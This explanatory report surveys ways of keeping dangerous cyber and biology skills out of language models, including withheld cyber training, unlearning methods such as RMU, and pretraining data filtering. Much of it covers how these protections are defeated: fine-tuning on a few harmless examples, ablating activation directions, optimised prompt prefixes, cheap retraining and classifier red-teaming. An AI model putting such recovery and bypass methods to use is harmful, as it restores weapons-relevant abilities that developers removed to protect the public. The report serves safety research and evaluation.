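The gap largely disappeared when the UK AI Security Institute tested an early version of Opus 5 on attacks against three simulated networks. It completed an attack on a company network in 8 of 10 attempts, comparable to Mythos 5. On a similar network with basic defences, its best attempt reached step 22 of 23, one step further than any earlier model, though it completed fewer steps on average than Mythos 5. On an industrial control system, it averaged more steps than Mythos 5, but neither model completed the attack.

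The institute built these networks with common weaknesses such as outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords. An attacker who can log in with a reused password has less need to write a difficult exploit, which may explain why Opus 5 did so well. The institute judged Opus 5 capable of attacking small, weakly defended company networks once it was inside. The simulations had no human defenders, so the results are weaker evidence about well-guarded companies. But withholding cyber training did little to protect the many organisations with weak security.

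### How separable the skill is

Finding flaws probably came with general programming skill because programmers do it all the time. A model that learns to trace a crash to its cause or review code is learning most of what it needs to spot a security flaw. But few ordinary programming tasks reward turning a crash into control of the machine. A model can learn parts of that skill elsewhere, such as how memory works and how to keep testing a hypothesis, but it gets little practice in combining them.

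Evidence from Mythos Preview also suggests that skill in finding vulnerabilities and skill in developing exploits can advance separately. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), an independent review, concluded that the model had improved sharply at developing exploits but that its gain in finding vulnerabilities was unclear.

However, the separation is far from complete. Anthropic withheld cyber training from both Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, but Opus 4.8 produced 2 complete exploits on ExploitBench and Opus 5 produced 99 eight weeks later. On the Firefox test, the number rose from 22 to 131. Claude Sonnet 5, a less capable model that Anthropic also did not optimise for cyber work, produced none on ExploitBench. Among models without this training, the ability to write exploits rose steeply with general ability, but later than the ability to find flaws.

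The UK AI Security Institute has drawn a similar conclusion from its tests, in which GPT-5.5 performed about as well as Mythos Preview, a model from another company. The Decoder reports that the institute increasingly sees hacking skill as a by-product of progress in programming and in working independently. If that is right, withholding cyber training delays the skill by about one model generation. Holding it back for longer would mean making the model worse at programming, which is one of the main things customers pay for.

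### Other differences between the models

Comparing Opus 5 with Mythos 5 cannot show how much of the gap comes from the withheld training. Mythos 5 was Anthropic's most capable model overall when it was released, so it might have written better exploits even if both models had received the same cyber training. Isolating the effect would require comparing Opus 5 with a copy that differed only in having this training, and Anthropic has not published such a comparison.

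Some indirect evidence suggests that the missing training mattered. Opus 5 matched or beat Fable 5, which has the same weights as Mythos 5, on several tests of programming and office work. It also outscored every other model on Frontier-Bench, a demanding test that includes programming tasks. If only general ability mattered, Opus 5 should have come closer to Mythos 5 on the Firefox exploits.

Another possible explanation is that Opus 5 is weaker at long tasks in general. Anthropic acknowledges that it has important limitations on long, independent research tasks in biology, where Mythos 5 is stronger. The widening gap between two and six hours on ExploitGym is consistent with either a general weakness on long tasks or a specific lack of practice with exploits. The institute's network attacks are some evidence against a general weakness, since they were also long and Opus 5 kept up fairly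 well.

### What the weaker skill bought

Anthropic let everyone use Opus 5 to look for vulnerabilities in source code, which Fable 5 blocked at the time. Anthropic expected Opus 5's classifiers to intervene about 85 per cent less often than Fable 5's. In *Claude Opus 5*, his review of the system card, Zvi Mowshowitz reports that they triggered 5 per cent of the time on Frontier-Bench, compared with 42 per cent for Fable 5. Opus 5 also came without Fable 5's 30-day data retention rule.

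The withheld training explains at most part of this. The biggest change was to stop blocking searches for flaws in source code, a task at which Opus 5 was almost as capable as Mythos 5. Anthropic justified this mainly by the benefit to programmers, who need to find flaws to fix them. In September it allowed the same searches on Fable 5.1, whose underlying model was much better than Opus 5 at writing exploits. Opus 5's weaker exploit writing probably made the July decision easier, since finding a flaw is less dangerous when the user's model struggles to exploit it, but the later release suggests that this weakness was not essential.

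Most offensive work had to stay blocked:

- Writing exploits, the skill that Anthropic had chosen not to train.
- Penetration testing, unless Anthropic had vetted the customer.
- Searching for flaws in compiled programs, the machine-readable form in which companies usually ship software. Attackers often have only this form, while defenders normally have the source code.

The line between source code and compiled programs is rough. Anyone, including attackers, can read the source code of open-source software. Mowshowitz points out that the rule favours companies that release only compiled programs.

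Anthropic's classifiers for Opus 5 caught nearly as large a share of harmful requests as Fable 5's did. Trajectory Labs spent about 100 hours attacking the safeguards and completed one of the test tasks, using a method that Anthropic did not expect to work on other tasks. 10a Labs spent 16 hours and completed none. Withholding the training reduced how often Anthropic had to interrupt honest users, but the company still needed both the classifiers and the vetting.

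Defenders also lose something, because they often write an exploit to prove that a flaw is real and urgent. A vetted security team can get a version of Opus 5 with fewer blocks, but removing blocks does not give the model the skill it lacks, so Mythos 5 would be a better choice for this work. Other users seem to lose very little. Anthropic made Opus 5 better than Opus 4.8 at programming and scientific work without training it on cyber tasks. By contrast, a model that had never read about computer security would probably program poorly.

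### Bringing the skill back

Part of the missing performance comes back without any training. The prompt to keep trying on ExploitBench recovered about half a step, and a skilled user can supply expertise the model lacks. In September, Jungco (2026) reported in *Claude Opus 5 Helped Researchers Breach OpenAI in 72 Hours* that security researchers had used the model in a real breach of OpenAI's internal systems. So even a model with a weakened skill can seriously help experts.

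Someone who stole the weights could also give the model the practice that Anthropic withheld. Nobody has published what that would cost, but it would probably be much cheaper than training a new model, since Opus 5 already programs well and can complete some exploits. Withholding training provides no tamper resistance of its own, because it doesn't make later training any harder.

Anthropic's own progress closed the gap first. Mowshowitz had predicted that declining to train on cyber tasks would not work for long. On 22 September, two months after Opus 5, the company released Opus 5.5, which matched or beat Mythos 5.1 on every cyber test in its system card. Mythos 5.1 had substantially outperformed Opus 5 on almost all such tests. Either Anthropic had abandoned its policy of withholding cyber training, or general progress had improved the model's cyber skills despite the policy.

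In either case, Anthropic went back to relying on the classifiers. It temporarily widened the safety margin on Opus 5.5 because of the model's abilities. A week later it released Sonnet 5.5, the first of its mid-range Sonnet models with cyber safeguards of this kind (Constantin, *Anthropic releases Claude Sonnet 5.5 with the cyber limits it reserved*, 2026). By October the safeguards on Anthropic's generally available models blocked most cyber work (Anthropic, *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026).

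## Unlearning: taking knowledge out of a trained model

Unlearning tries to remove knowledge that a model has already learned from its pretraining data, which withholding training in a skill does not do. Developers usually fine-tune the finished model until it no longer shows the knowledge. They need two collections of text: a forget set, with examples of the subject the model should lose, and a retain set, with examples of what it should keep.

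Researchers first developed unlearning for privacy. Under laws such as the EU's data protection regulation, people can ask a company to delete their records, but a model trained on those records may have memorised them. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, consider privacy the most viable use of unlearning, because the company knows which records to remove. In safety work, nobody has a complete list of the texts that make a model dangerous.

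Unlearning still appeals to safety researchers because they can apply it to an existing model, and it costs far less than pretraining a new one.

### The WMDP test

The standard test for unlearning dangerous knowledge is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), which Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark*. The published version has 3,668 multiple-choice questions: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on computer security and 408 on chemistry.

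A public exam on building weapons would help people build them, so WMDP's questions cover knowledge that comes before the dangerous knowledge, is closely related to it or forms one component of it. Experts also removed questions they judged too sensitive. Li and colleagues kept 122 of the removed biology questions as a private test, and the model they tried scored about the same on the private and public questions, both before and after unlearning. This is good evidence that WMDP is a reasonable proxy for more dangerous knowledge.

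Each question has four options, so guessing gives 25 per cent. The test takes the option the model assigns the highest probability as its answer, so a model can't score low just by refusing to answer. A model whose score falls from 64 per cent to about 25 seems to have lost the knowledge.

But such a score can't rule out suppression, because the model may still reveal the knowledge when asked in another way. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) cites an early method that was supposed to make a model forget the world of Harry Potter. Other researchers recovered the information in several ways, including simply changing the format of the questions.

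### How RMU scrambles a subject

Li and colleagues also proposed representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), a method that many later studies have tested. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a long list of numbers for every token, called activations, which the next layer uses as input. RMU trains the model to produce useless activations at one fairly early layer whenever the text is about the forbidden subject, so the later layers receive little useful information.

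Training consists of adjusting the weights to lower a number called the loss, which measures how far the model is from what the developer wants. RMU's loss has two parts:

L = L_forget + α · L_retain

L_forget = the average of ‖M_updated(t) − c·u‖² over the tokens of the forget set

L_retain = the average of ‖M_updated(t) − M_frozen(t)‖² over the tokens of the retain set

The symbols have these meanings:

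- t is a token.
- M_updated(t) is the token's list of activations at the chosen layer, in the model that the developer is training.
- M_frozen(t) is the same list in an untouched copy of the original model.
- u is a random direction, meaning a list of random numbers scaled to a total length of 1. The developer draws it once and then keeps it fixed.
- c sets how far to push the activations in that direction.
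- ‖ ‖² is the squared distance between two lists: subtract them number by number, square each difference and add up the squares.
- α sets how much the retain part counts against the forget part.

Suppose a layer had only two activations per token, u was (0.6, 0.8) and c was 10. The target for every token in the forget set would then be (6, 8). A token with activations (1, 2) adds 5² + 6² = 61 to the forget loss, and training pushes it towards (6, 8) whatever the token means. A retain token whose activations have drifted from (2, 1) to (2, 1.5) adds 0.25 to the retain loss. With α at 100, this adds 25 to the total loss, so training also pushes the activations back towards (2, 1).

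Li and colleagues' experiments suggested that the size of the push matters because later layers process very large activations poorly. The direction can be random, but it has to stay the same from step to step. Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Beyond forgetting* that if the developer drew a new direction at every step, the pushes would point in unrelated directions and the activations would stay close to the original ones.

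The method takes little compute, partly because it changes weights only in the chosen layer and the two before it. Li and colleagues used biology papers and passages about hacking from the code-sharing site GitHub as the forget set, and Wikipedia articles as the retain set. They had also prepared retain sets of harmless biology and computing text, but the method worked better without them, since training on text so close to the forbidden subjects tended to restore the knowledge being removed. They did not try to unlearn chemistry because they were unsure that the benefit would outweigh the damage to the model's general abilities.

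RMU did well on the standard tests. On Zephyr-7B, a small open-weight model, it cut the WMDP biology score from 63.7 to 31.2 per cent and the computer security score from 44.0 to 28.2. Zephyr's score on MMLU, a general exam in 57 subjects, fell only from 58.1 to 57.1. On the larger Yi-34B, RMU cut the biology score from 75.3 to 30.7 per cent and the MMLU score by two points. Of three older methods, the one that lowered Zephyr's biology score most left it at 43.8 per cent and ruined the model's ability to hold a conversation.

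RMU lowered the overall MMLU score only slightly, but scores in virology and computer security fell steeply, although MMLU tests only introductory knowledge of these subjects. Scores in college biology and college computer science barely changed.

### Junk in the activations

Li and colleagues checked whether RMU had merely hidden the knowledge by using probes, which are simple programs trained to predict the right answer from a model's activations. The probes did only slightly better than guessing, and the researchers took this as a sign that RMU had done more than mask the information. But probes use only the activations, which RMU scrambles, so the knowledge may still be in the weights.

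*Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, an informal research note from 2024, examined what happens inside the unlearned Zephyr model. When a prompt is about a forbidden subject, the model adds a large random vector to its own activations and then produces gibberish. The researchers estimated the vector's direction and blocked the model from writing anything in that direction. The model became coherent again and regained about 71 per cent of the score it had lost in biology and 45 per cent of what it had lost in computer security. Much of the apparent forgetting therefore came from noise added on top of intact knowledge. As far as this method could show, the rest came from deeper changes to the model.

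In a comment under the note, one of RMU's creators wondered whether RMU should still count as unlearning, and thought "circuit breaking" might be a better description. Circuit breaking, a related method that Zou and colleagues introduced in 2024, trains the model so that its activations on harmful text point at a right angle to their original direction, whereas RMU pushes activations towards one random direction. It is meant to interrupt many kinds of harmful answers rather than delete one subject.

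### Ten harmless examples

If unlearning had erased the knowledge, a little training on harmless text could not bring it back. Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) tested this on Zephyr-7B in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*. They compared two unlearning methods, RMU and NPO, with ordinary refusal training on the same hazardous subjects. They then fine-tuned each model on ten examples from the retain set, which contained none of the hazardous material.

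| Method | Biology score after treatment | After ten harmless examples | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 29.9% | 61.6% | 92% |
| NPO | 29.5% | 52.7% | 66% |
| Refusal training | 27.9% | 57.0% | 80% |

The original model scored 64.4 per cent. With 1,000 harmless examples, all three models recovered fully.

RMU was therefore easier to undo than the refusal training that unlearning is meant to improve on. NPO was somewhat harder to undo than RMU, but it lowered the model's MMLU score by six points, compared with one point for RMU.

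Łucki and colleagues also recovered the knowledge without changing any weights. Removing certain directions from the activations brought RMU's score back to 64.7 per cent. Adding a piece of text, optimised on just six questions, before each question brought it to 53.9 per cent. These methods cannot teach the model facts, so the facts must have remained in the model after unlearning. However, finding the text required access to the model's weights, so an ordinary customer of an AI company would find this much harder.

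### Deeb and Roger's test

Relearning experiments can be ambiguous. If someone retrains an unlearned model on the facts it was supposed to lose and it then answers correctly, the retraining may have recovered knowledge that was still in the model or taught it again. Measuring how quickly the model relearns helps, but nobody knows exactly how fast relearning must be to show that the knowledge was never removed.

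Deeb and Roger avoid this problem by retraining the model on some of the removed facts and testing it on others. Their test has four steps:

1. Collect facts that do not help anyone guess one another, such as the years of unrelated events.
2. Unlearn all of them.
3. Retrain the model on four-fifths of the facts.
4. Ask about the remaining fifth.

Suppose developers use unlearning to try to remove hundreds of dates from a model, including the World Health Organization's founding in 1948. Retraining the model on the other dates gives it no information about this one. A model that had lost the date would still have to guess, so if it can now answer 1948, the date must have survived in its weights and the retraining only made it accessible again.

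Deeb and Roger define removal by the same reasoning. If the organisation had been founded in 1949 instead, the original model would have had slightly different weights. Unlearning has removed the fact only if nobody could tell from the unlearned weights which of the two years is correct. Mathematically, the mutual information between those weights and the correct year must be zero.

They applied the test to Llama 3 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, using RMU and two other methods. Gradient difference trains the model to do worse on the forget set while doing well on the retain set, and the other method trains it on wrong answers. The facts came from a set of dates of twentieth-century events, MMLU, and a version of WMDP without overlapping questions. They retrained the model on 628 questions and then tested it on 157 others.

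For every method and all three sources, the retrained model reached at least 88 per cent of the accuracy that the original model had after the same retraining. This figure slightly overstates the recovery, because a model that knew nothing would still get a quarter of the questions right by guessing. If the original scored 70 per cent, for example, guessing alone would count as a 36 per cent recovery. After correcting for guessing, the recovery was still about four-fifths of the knowledge.

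Stronger unlearning didn't solve the problem. When Deeb and Roger applied RMU so strongly that the model's accuracy on the material it should have kept fell to 25 per cent, retraining still recovered most of the unlearned dates.

The result was different for recently learned facts. Deeb and Roger fine-tuned the model on random birthdays of invented people and then made it unlearn them. After gradient difference or training on wrong answers, recovery stayed below 35 per cent, close to what a model that had never seen the birthdays would achieve. The test can therefore detect removal. The experiment also casts doubt on studies that measure unlearning with invented facts, because knowledge from pretraining seems much harder to remove.

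A high recovery rate proves that the model still had the knowledge, but a low rate could also occur because the method hid each fact in a different part of the model, so that uncovering some did not uncover the rest. The test also requires independent facts, so it can't be used for a skill such as programming, where practice on one task helps with the next.

### Eight methods against eleven attacks

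Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest of these comparisons in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. They used eight methods to make Llama 3 8B unlearn hazardous biology and saved the model at different stages, which gave them 65 versions. They tested each version against five attacks that changed only the prompt and six that tampered with the model's activations or weights.

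The table shows some of their results. ELM is a method for erasing concepts, and TAR trains a model to withstand tampering. The last column is a score for the quality of the model's conversation.

| Method | WMDP biology | After the best prompt attack | After the best tampering attack | Conversation (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70% | 75% | 71% | 7.8 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 6.8 |
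| Circuit breaking | 26% | 28% | 66% | 7.6 |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 7.6 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 1.2 |

Circuit breaking gave the best overall balance between forgetting the subject and keeping other abilities, but tampering restored most of what it had suppressed. Only TAR resisted tampering well, and it left a model that could barely write a fluent answer. Che and colleagues do not count this as a success, because such a model is of little use to an attacker or anyone else.

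Restoring the knowledge took very little training. The fine-tuning attacks used at most 16 training steps and 128 examples. For six of the eight methods, a single step raised the score by more than 25 percentage points. Some attacks trained on biology papers, so they could have taught the model something new, but one step on 64 passages seems very unlikely to have taught it so much.

The prompt attacks were far less successful, especially against circuit breaking. This matters for a company that keeps its weights secret and does not allow fine-tuning, since its customers can attack only through prompts. Fine-tuning did at least as well as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 versions. Che and colleagues therefore suggest that companies use tampering as a stress test, which gives a cautious estimate of what future jailbreaks might extract.

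### Training a fresh model to imitate the unlearned one

The best response to these findings is to discard the old weights. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, first make a model unlearn a subject in the usual way, then distil it into a new model that starts from random weights. The new model learns to copy the old one's behaviour but isn't exposed to its hidden knowledge, because that behaviour doesn't express it.

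One of their experiments shows why the fresh start matters. They trained one small model on English and Korean, and another, the "oracle", on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the oracle until the two gave almost identical outputs on both languages, and trained a third model, starting from random weights, to imitate the oracle in the same way. All three now appeared not to know Korean. But during 500 steps of training on Korean text, the formerly bilingual model learned the language far faster than the other two, which learned at about the same pace.

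An arithmetic experiment, with multiplication and division as the forbidden skills, gave the same result. So even when a model's answers suggest perfect unlearning, the ability can remain in its weights. This is a serious problem for any regulator or company that hopes to certify removal by asking a model questions.

In practice nobody has a perfect oracle to imitate, so Lee and colleagues repeated the experiment with models unlearned by ordinary methods, including RMU. The fresh copies were again much slower to relearn, and in some cases almost as slow as a model that had never seen the forbidden material. The result depended on how well the unlearning had worked. In arithmetic, RMU had damaged addition and left some multiplication in place, and the copy of that model was less robust.

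Training a new model from scratch takes a lot of compute, so Lee and colleagues also developed a partial version called UNDO. It damages the unlearned model's weights, then repairs the model by training it to imitate the undamaged version. At a damage setting of 0.6, for example, UNDO shrinks every weight to 40 per cent of its value and adds random noise. More damage makes the forgetting more durable, but the repair then takes more compute.

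At its strongest setting, UNDO was as hard to reverse as retraining from scratch on perfectly filtered data, and used 60 to 80 per cent of the computing power. It also needed labels for only 0.01 per cent of the pretraining data, whereas filtering requires a person or program to check all of it.

That result comes from models with about 100 million weights, thousands of times smaller than the leading ones, and from subjects with unusually clear boundaries. Korean is easier to separate from English than dangerous virology is from ordinary virology. When Lee and colleagues tried UNDO on WMDP with Google's two-billion-weight Gemma-2-2B, it again slowed relearning, but other methods offered a similar balance between durability and general ability. The model also lost nearly 5 per cent on MMLU. The researchers attribute these weaker results to a lack of training, because their budget limited them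 to repairing the model with only 0.015 per cent as much data as Google had used for pretraining. This explanation is plausible, but testing it would require repeating the experiment with a larger budget.

The method is hard to justify for a company's largest model. A developer that has to use 60 to 80 per cent of the computing needed to train a new model might prefer to train one from scratch without the dangerous text, which has proved more durable. The method makes more sense for smaller models, because developers already distil large models into smaller ones that are cheaper to run, and applying unlearning to the large model first would add little computing.

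### Methods from 2026

Much of the newer research tries to make unlearning survive retraining. *Faithful Dual-constrained Erasure for Robust LLM Safety Alignment* (2026) attributes the failures to "spurious suppressors". During unlearning, a model can lower its score on the forget set by activating neurons that suppress the knowledge without erasing it. The method tries to keep training from using such neurons while protecting the model's general knowledge. In the paper's experiments, it clearly outperformed earlier methods.

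Two other papers look for the weakness in the activations. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) emphasises the activations' minor components, which contribute little to the overall pattern. *RepSelect* (2026) targets only selected representations and tests its method with fine-tuning attacks, as Deeb and Roger had urged.

For tamper-resistant unlearning, the Singapore Consensus reports a figure of several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning. That is much better than 16 steps, but still a tiny fraction of the training that gave the model its knowledge. Anyone with the hardware to fine-tune an open-weight model could probably run several hundred steps.

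In *Exclusive Unlearning* (2026), the developer lists what the model should keep, rather than what it should forget, and the model forgets everything else. The developer therefore doesn't need to foresee every danger. This approach might suit a model that only has to answer questions about tax law, for example. It suits a general assistant much less well, because people value such a model for helping with things that nobody thought to list.

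### Problems that durable unlearning would leave

Even if unlearning became impossible to reverse, a model may still rebuild what it has lost from harmless facts, which is one of the problems that Barez and colleagues describe. For example, it might reconstruct a method of attacking software from ordinary programming concepts. Unlearning could prevent this only by removing some of those concepts too. The risk probably grows as models get better at reasoning, so a model passing a test today may be weak evidence that a more capable successor with the same gaps in its knowledge would pass.

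Unlearning can also have side effects. Barez and colleagues warn that a model without detailed knowledge of security flaws may fail to avoid them in the programs it writes. They also suggest that a model that has lost one way of making a toxic chemical might propose another that is harder to detect, though they did not observe this. Repeated unlearning adds to the damage because each round starts from a model that earlier rounds have weakened.

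Dang and colleagues have since produced a side effect deliberately, by replacing RMU's random direction with one associated with positive sentiment in Zephyr-7B. The model's WMDP score still fell to about chance, but its accuracy at recognising negative film reviews fell from 82.5 to 43.9 per cent, compared with a fall to 77.1 per cent when the direction was random. MMLU scores were nearly the same in both cases, so a developer who ran only the two standard tests, WMDP and MMLU, would not have noticed the side effect.

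This example also shows that unlearning is hard to verify. A developer has to show that the knowledge is gone, that nobody can recover it, that the model cannot rebuild it and that nothing else important has changed. Each claim covers every possible prompt, attack or task, but developers can test only some of these. Barez and colleagues recommend examining the model's internal workings as well as its answers, but acknowledge that researchers do not yet adequately understand how a model's weights relate to its knowledge.

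The last problem is that the knowledge is often dual-use, so removing it also harms honest users. The steep fall in RMU's virology scores is an example. Li and colleagues suggest that companies offer the unlearned model to the public and the original to people they have vetted, such as virologists and security professionals. Unlike Fable 5 and Mythos 5, these two models would have different weights, so a jailbreak of the public model would also have to overcome the damage to its activations, which few of the prompt attacks in Che and colleagues' study did. The company would have to maintain two models and keep both sets of weights secret, and a student revising for a virology exam would still get the worse model.

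## Leaving dangerous subjects out of a language model's training data

Unlearning tries to remove knowledge that a model already has, but usually hides it instead. In data filtering, the developer removes documents about a dangerous subject from the training data before pretraining, so the model learns little or nothing about the subject. Anyone who wants the model to have the ability then has to teach it the subject.

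Some companies already filter their training data, but they publish little about it. OpenAI's technical report *gpt-oss* mentions that the company removed hazardous biosecurity knowledge from the training data for its open-weight models, using filters from an earlier model, GPT-4o. In Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), Stella Biderman of the research group EleutherAI called the large developers "incredibly secretive" about such work. Most of the detailed evidence comes from researchers who have trained much smaller models to study filtering.

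### A keyword list and a classifier

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained language models with 6.9 billion weights each, varying mainly how much biology they filtered out of the training data. They wanted the filtered models to lack the knowledge covered by the biology questions in the WMDP benchmark, such as how to modify viruses.

The filter works in two stages. The first searches every training document for terms related to biological risks. To compile the list, the researchers had a language model pick out scientific terms from about 15,000 papers on the target subjects and check that each was relevant to those risks. They then dropped terms that were too common in ordinary biology papers, which left 6,178, including "filoviruses" and "viral assembly". Documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 91 per cent of the total, go straight into the training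 data.

The second stage is a classifier, a small language model that reads the flagged documents and puts back those it scores as harmless. In tests, the keyword list caught 98 per cent of the documents on the target subjects, but only about half of the documents it flagged were about those subjects. That share is probably lower in ordinary web text, where such documents are much rarer than in the test collection. The list includes "bioinformatics" and "vertebrate cells", terms that are common throughout biology.

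The strong version of the filter skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document. It removed 8.4 per cent of the documents in the main web text and 9.4 per cent of those in a smaller, more scientific collection used at the end of pretraining. A weaker version ran the classifier on the smaller collection and removed 5.0 per cent of it. All the models trained on 550 billion tokens, so the filtered models did not train on less text than the others.

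Filtering took little computation because a simple word search handled most of the text. Even running both stages on all the data added only 0.83 per cent to the computation needed to train the model.

Multiple-choice tests can overstate what a model knows. On WMDP's biology questions, always choosing the longest answer gets 46 per cent right. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a second test in which the model scored each answer without seeing the others.

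| Test | No filter | Strong filter | Weaker filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous biology, options shown | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| Dangerous biology, options hidden | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| MMLU | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

Across the two biology tests, the strong filter lowered the average score from 39.7 to 29.9 per cent. Guessing would score 25 per cent, so the filter removed about two-thirds of the knowledge the tests could detect. When the answer options were hidden, the model did no better than guessing.

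Filtering hardly changed general ability. But the researchers' main comparisons used parts of MMLU that leave out virology and medical genomics, the subjects where scores were most likely to fall. The unfiltered model was also weak, because the researchers stopped training it once it could answer half of the original WMDP questions, so the results are less informative about models that know much more biology.

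### Ten thousand steps of retraining

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to train the missing knowledge into the filtered models by fine-tuning them for about 10,000 steps on roughly 300 million tokens from scientific papers on the target subjects. The filtered models resisted this far better than models protected with circuit breaking after pretraining. Filtering improved on earlier safeguards more than tenfold.

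A second experiment gives better evidence that the knowledge was absent rather than hidden. The researchers fine-tuned the models for just as long on ordinary Wikipedia text. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, much as unlearning had in the earlier experiment with ten harmless examples, but the filtered models' biology scores did not rise.

Ten thousand steps of retraining is still a small job. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates its cost from O'Brien and colleagues' figures. One full retraining run takes close to 10 hours on a single H200, a powerful AI chip that costs about $5 an hour to rent. An attacker with suitable documents and the skill to fine-tune a model could therefore undo the filtering for about $50.

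O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone who can run 100 training steps can probably run thousands. They expect the main obstacle to be obtaining the documents to train on. Creating the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000, and assembling truly dangerous material would require rarer expertise.

This argument is reasonable, but the $200,000 also paid for experts to write exam questions, which an attacker doesn't need. The papers in the retraining set came from PubMed, a public index of medical research. O'Brien and colleagues withheld the documents their filter had removed, as a precaution, but they published the filtering code, which an attacker could use to find dangerous text and keep it. Having to collect the data would probably stop a novice working alone, but it seems much less likely to stop a group that includes a few biologists.

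The researchers also tried to strengthen the filter by having a language model write false versions of the dangerous papers, which they mixed into the last stage of pretraining. At best, this made the models slightly slower to relearn the subject, and it often raised their biology scores. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that even false biology made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

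### Filtering tokens instead of documents

A document filter has to keep or discard a whole page, even when only a few sentences concern the subject being removed. A filter for medical text, for example, may encounter an article about growing vegetables in water that mentions food poisoning, or a novel that describes an operation. The model learns some medicine if the filter keeps these pages, but loses the rest of their content if it doesn't. Models can learn from such short passages. GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, learned some basic French from phrases quoted in the English documents it was trained on.

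Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed only the tokens that carried the unwanted knowledge. They used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject because their models, with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights, were too small to show dangerous abilities. They wanted the models to retain knowledge of biology, a neighbouring subject.

To label individual tokens, Rathi and Radford started with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations down into thousands of features. Another language model described each feature in words, such as "references to health and medical information". The researchers found 600 medical features and labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them. They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one, so that it covered whole phrases such as "insert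 the catheter". This method is too slow for billions of tokens, so they used the labels to train a small classifier and ran it on the full training data.

The researchers tested two ways of filtering the labelled tokens. Loss masking lets the model read medical phrases, but the model isn't trained to predict them. Removal, the stronger method, replaces each medical token with a blank marker, so the model doesn't see the phrase at all.

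In the largest models, both document filtering and token filtering lowered scores on two medical exams to about chance. When the models had to answer everyday health questions in their own words, token filtering made correct answers roughly ten times rarer, while document filtering had a smaller effect. One filtered model wrote that "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria". Token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology and had no noticeable effect on other subjects.

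### What a 7,000-fold slowdown means

Rathi and Radford measure a filter's strength as a compute slowdown: the compute used to train the filtered model divided by the compute an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well. For their largest model, token removal gave a slowdown of more than 7,000, while document filtering gave a slowdown of about 30.

These numbers can be converted into model sizes. In these experiments, a model with twice as many weights also trained on twice as much text, so computing rose with the square of the model's size. The square root of 7,000 is about 84, so on medical text the filtered model with 1.8 billion weights performed roughly like an unfiltered one with 21 million. For document filtering, the equivalent is about 330 million. A model with 21 million weights is smaller than any in the study, so the exact figure of 7,000 probably depends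 on extending the trend beyond the measured range. The difference between the two kinds of filter is too large for this extrapolation to explain.

The slowdown grew as models got larger. Suppose that the error on medical text falls with computing C as follows:

unfiltered error = A · C^(−a)

filtered error = B · C^(−b)

A and B are constants, and a and b set how fast each error falls. In the experiments, b was smaller than a, because the filtered model has little medical text to learn from and so gains less from extra training. Setting the two errors equal gives a slowdown proportional to C^(1 − b/a). If b were half of a, for example, a hundredfold increase in computing would make the slowdown ten times larger.

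This is encouraging for developers of large models, and Maiwald and colleagues cite another study that found the same trend in models of up to 5 billion weights. But leading models are far larger, and Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse, since a capable enough model might learn a dangerous subject from the few examples the filter misses.

### How fast filtered models relearn

A 7,000-fold slowdown describes how little the model knows before anyone retrains it. An attacker wouldn't necessarily need 7,000 times as much computation to restore the knowledge. Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their largest models on medical papers and measured how much text each needed to catch up with the unfiltered model. Compared with a model treated with RMU, the unlearning method, the model with token removal needed 13 times as much text and the model with document filtering needed 1.5 times as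 much.

*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) ran a similar test on models with up to about a billion weights. At the largest size, the model with document filtering caught up after about 100,000 tokens of medical papers, roughly the length of a novel. Token filtering raised this to 230,000. Both amounts are far smaller than the 300 million tokens in O'Brien and colleagues' experiment.

Much of the difference probably comes from what the researchers measured. Glarou and Jaggi stopped counting when a model could predict the text of medical papers as well as the unfiltered model, which a model can partly do by learning the style and vocabulary of such papers. O'Brien and colleagues tested their models on specific facts, which are closer to what an attacker would want. O'Brien and colleagues also used larger models and a narrower subject.

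Glarou and Jaggi's results also suggest that larger models won't be harder to retrain. For document filtering, the text needed for retraining fell slightly, from 130,000 tokens in their smallest model to 100,000 in their largest. A larger filtered model may start further behind an unfiltered one, but it also learns faster.

The paper's own method supplements filtering: after every 50 steps of ordinary pretraining, the model takes one step on the removed medical documents that adjusts its weights to predict them worse. At the largest model size, this raised the required retraining to about 2.1 million tokens, 20 times as much as with document filtering alone, and the advantage grew with model size. General text prediction worsened only slightly. Still, 2.1 million tokens is a small amount of fine-tuning for anyone who has the relevant medical papers.

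### Anthropic's experiment on weapons knowledge

Medicine and WMDP biology are both stand-ins for more dangerous subjects, but Anthropic has also filtered training data for information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons themselves. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company scored every document in a training set for harmfulness, removed those above a threshold and pretrained a model on the rest. The company compared this model with one trained on the same number of unfiltered documents.

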